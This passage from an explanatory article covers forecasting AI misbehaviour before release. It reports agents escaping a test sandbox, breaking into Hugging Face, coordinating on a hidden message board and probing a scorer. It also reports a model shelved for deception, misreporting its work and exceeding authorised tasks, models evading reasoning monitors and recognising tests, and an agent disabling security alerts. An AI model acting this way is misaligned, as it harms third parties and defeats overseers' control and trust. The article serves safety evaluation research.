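999,000 × 0.000001 + 1,000 × 0.01 ≈ 1 + 10 = 11

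The tests were accurate for ordinary prompts, but the total is 11 times the forecast. The new prompts make up 0.1 per cent of all prompts and cause about 91 per cent of the total. Even 100 of them a day would bring the total to twice the forecast.

Even a new test of 10,000 random prompts from the changed traffic would have about a 90 per cent chance of producing no harmful outputs.

Users' prompts change with new applications, world events, newly connected tools and the time of year, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who work at OpenAI, found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation.

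Test prompts can also differ from real ones by design. When OpenAI published its tests of Anthropic's Claude 4 models, it warned that the test environments were deliberately difficult and that the results did not directly represent real-world misbehaviour.

### Attackers who adapt

Jones and colleagues limited their misuse forecasts to "non-adaptive" adversaries, whose prompts don't depend on how the model responds. Real attackers can read a refusal and try a different prompt, so what they send depends partly on the developer's defences.

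Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts a day. They use method A for 9,900 of them, and it works 20 per cent of the time. They use method B for the other 100, and it works 10 per cent of the time. The expected number of successes is 1,980 + 10 = 1,990. The developer then blocks method A completely. If the attackers keep using both methods in the same proportions, the expected number falls to the 10 successes from method B. If they switch entirely to method B, it is 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000 successes.

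A sample of past attacks would support the forecast of 10. A red team that can change methods would give a more realistic estimate, but only for attackers with similar skill and patience.

### Agents and long tasks

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its input grows with every action it takes and every file or tool result it reads, so a tester who knows the first prompt knows only a small part of the full input.

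The consequences of an instruction can also depend on which tools the agent has. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes an agent whose user told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. The same instruction would have been harmless in a chat without tools.

Long tasks also provide more chances to fail. If an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of taking a harmful action at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one such action in 500 steps is

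1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

In practice the steps aren't independent, because an agent that has failed several times may start trying things it would not have tried at first.

### Evaluation awareness

A model may behave differently in a test because it recognises the test. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model judged whether each record came from a test or from real use. One monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested, and another searched for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how the work will be graded or overseen.

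| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real use | Alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies the record as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 61.9–76.0% |

The separate copy often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Its success shows that a model can recognise the tests, but not that recognising them changes its behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

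OpenAI reported in December that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, even though one might expect models to behave better when they know someone is testing them. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in use. In this case, the tests were more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often each would misbehave.

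In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, built simulated situations in which a model might withhold or distort information relevant to its task. They found such behaviour in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Evaluation awareness reportedly rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run in this study. OpenAI later found that metagaming had increased while it trained o3 and newer models to be more capable, in games and capability tests as well as alignment tests.

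Developers now discuss the problem in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. According to the trade publication Forkast, Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 20.6 per cent from 2025, because the models differ and the tests may too.

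OpenAI's November card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports still more signs of evaluation awareness, according to passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It also reports that the model evades monitoring of its written reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra does in some tests. Monitors that read this reasoning can miss a model that recognises a test without saying so in its reasoning, so the true rate of awareness may be higher than the measured rate.

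### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. Agents got out of the environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, an internal research model accounted for most of the activity, and the agents ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

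OpenAI had already seen smaller versions of this behaviour. On 8 May, an agent in training received a task that it couldn't complete without internet access, and it tried to get online by breaking into a shared internal service. Within a week, agents were using the service to leave messages for one another. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden access.

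On 27 June, a security alert led staff to discover similar activity during a cybersecurity test, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. It rebuilt the service, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents found another way out the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. It also says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand how significant the communication was.

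The warnings came from monitoring and chance observations. OpenAI did not build a test of how readily models compromise infrastructure until after the incident. It also reviewed its training records then and found that, during one of the research model's training runs, agents had become more likely to probe their environment. The overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly constant, but the more serious kind had risen sharply. A forecast based on the overall rate would have missed that rise.

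Tasks that agents could not complete were a large part of the problem. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up than a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to take part. An average over short attempts at solvable tasks would have been a poor guide to long attempts at impossible ones.

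At OpenAI's offices, two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

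The usual calculation of aggregate risk can fail for agents because it treats each output as an independent draw. In this case, one agent's messages became part of another agent's input, and more than 50 agents joined the board within hours of the first message. Testing each agent alone would not have shown how it would behave after reading advice from hundreds of others.

METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, although METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented such a check. Here, awareness of the test contributed to the harmful behaviour instead of hiding it. OpenAI's own report puts more emphasis on a search for solutions. METR's investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents, so the account of missed warnings comes only from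 OpenAI.

OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the same models would have been much safer in its products. In preliminary tests with the software and system prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell to less than 1 per cent of its original level. A test under product conditions could therefore have given a reassuring result while the models remained dangerous in the research environment.

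OpenAI then used the incident to design a test of whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to OpenAI's announcement of Astra. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a different simulation. Astra's greater skill may explain part of that result. Still, a score of zero on a test built from one incident is weak evidence about how a model will behave in other situations.

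### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's internal tests did find problems before release, and the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking.

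Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but it does not identify the evaluations. Mint adds that the model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

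Exceeding authority and misreporting work were familiar problems by September, so OpenAI knew what to look for. The tests only had to show that the new model was worse than the old one, not predict which users' requests would cause trouble or how often. OpenAI never released the model, so nobody can compare the test results with its behaviour in public use.

The concern about honest reporting remained after the next release. In passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says that both GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

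### Comparing forecasts with real use

Williams and colleagues tried to make tests resemble real use by starting from real conversations. They cut off ChatGPT conversations with an older model just before one of its replies and had the new model write that reply instead. A grading model then labelled the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving users about tools. The share of replies with a given label was the forecast of how often that misbehaviour would occur in use. After release, the researchers applied the same labels to real conversations with the new model.

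The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they looked at the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They measured the error as a factor:

error = the larger of predicted / observed and observed / predicted

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in the forecast for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most forecasts across the releases were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate.

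When the true rate of misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. On the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's older tests also covered, it was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for those tests. The older tests used prompts chosen because they had caused misbehaviour before.

Predicting the rates themselves was harder. Across three releases, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so reusing the previous model's rates would probably also give a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's prediction was closer than the previous model's rate for only 11 of the 20 kinds. Williams and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would be more accurate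 overall, and the results did not support it.

The simulation did better where rates had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, winning 8 of 11 comparisons. But a forecast of no change is necessarily wrong in those cases, and a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own period of use. This removed the difference in prompts but kept the differences between the simulation and the real product, which caused most of the largest errors. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in users' prompts therefore mattered less than expected, at least between similar models released a few months apart. A model with new abilities might attract very different requests. The study also excluded business accounts and conversations with attached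 files.

Forecasts were worse when Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with older prompts, using 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts identified the safer of two models 63.9 per cent of the time. Outside researchers can make these less reliable forecasts without access to a developer's private data.

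Agents are harder to simulate, because an unreleased model shouldn't have access to live systems. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses, and gave it access to the original session, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool calls. A judge based on GPT-5.4, asked to tell simulated sessions from real ones, mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have these aids, the figure was 11.6 per cent.

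The simulated chats also caused much less evaluation awareness than ordinary tests. All three measures for GPT-5.2 were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. But OpenAI warned in December that more capable models may notice inconsistencies in simulated tool responses, so developers will have to keep checking the forecasts.

Predicted and observed rates can agree even when both are wrong, because both depend on the same grading model. If that model fails to recognise a kind of harm, neither rate will include it.

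### Limited release and monitoring

A developer can also give a model to a small group first and revise its tests based on what happens. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access. Employees' work differs from the public's, though, so other failures could still appear after a wider release.

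Monitoring can correct a bad forecast quickly if the failure is fairly common. Based on the forecast for calculator hacking, an operator would expect 0.34 cases in the first 20,000 conversations, but at the true rate there would be about seven. If the forecast were correct, the chance of seeing seven or more would be below one in ten million, so the operator could safely reject the forecast.

Rare failures take much longer to detect. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of including one, and monitoring may not find the problem until the harm has happened. They suggest using a form of importance sampling to choose which conversations to simulate. OpenAI also uses auditing agents to search for such failures.

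Outside evaluators may find gaps that a developer's staff missed. In November 2026, OpenAI named four organisations that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. The same week, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.
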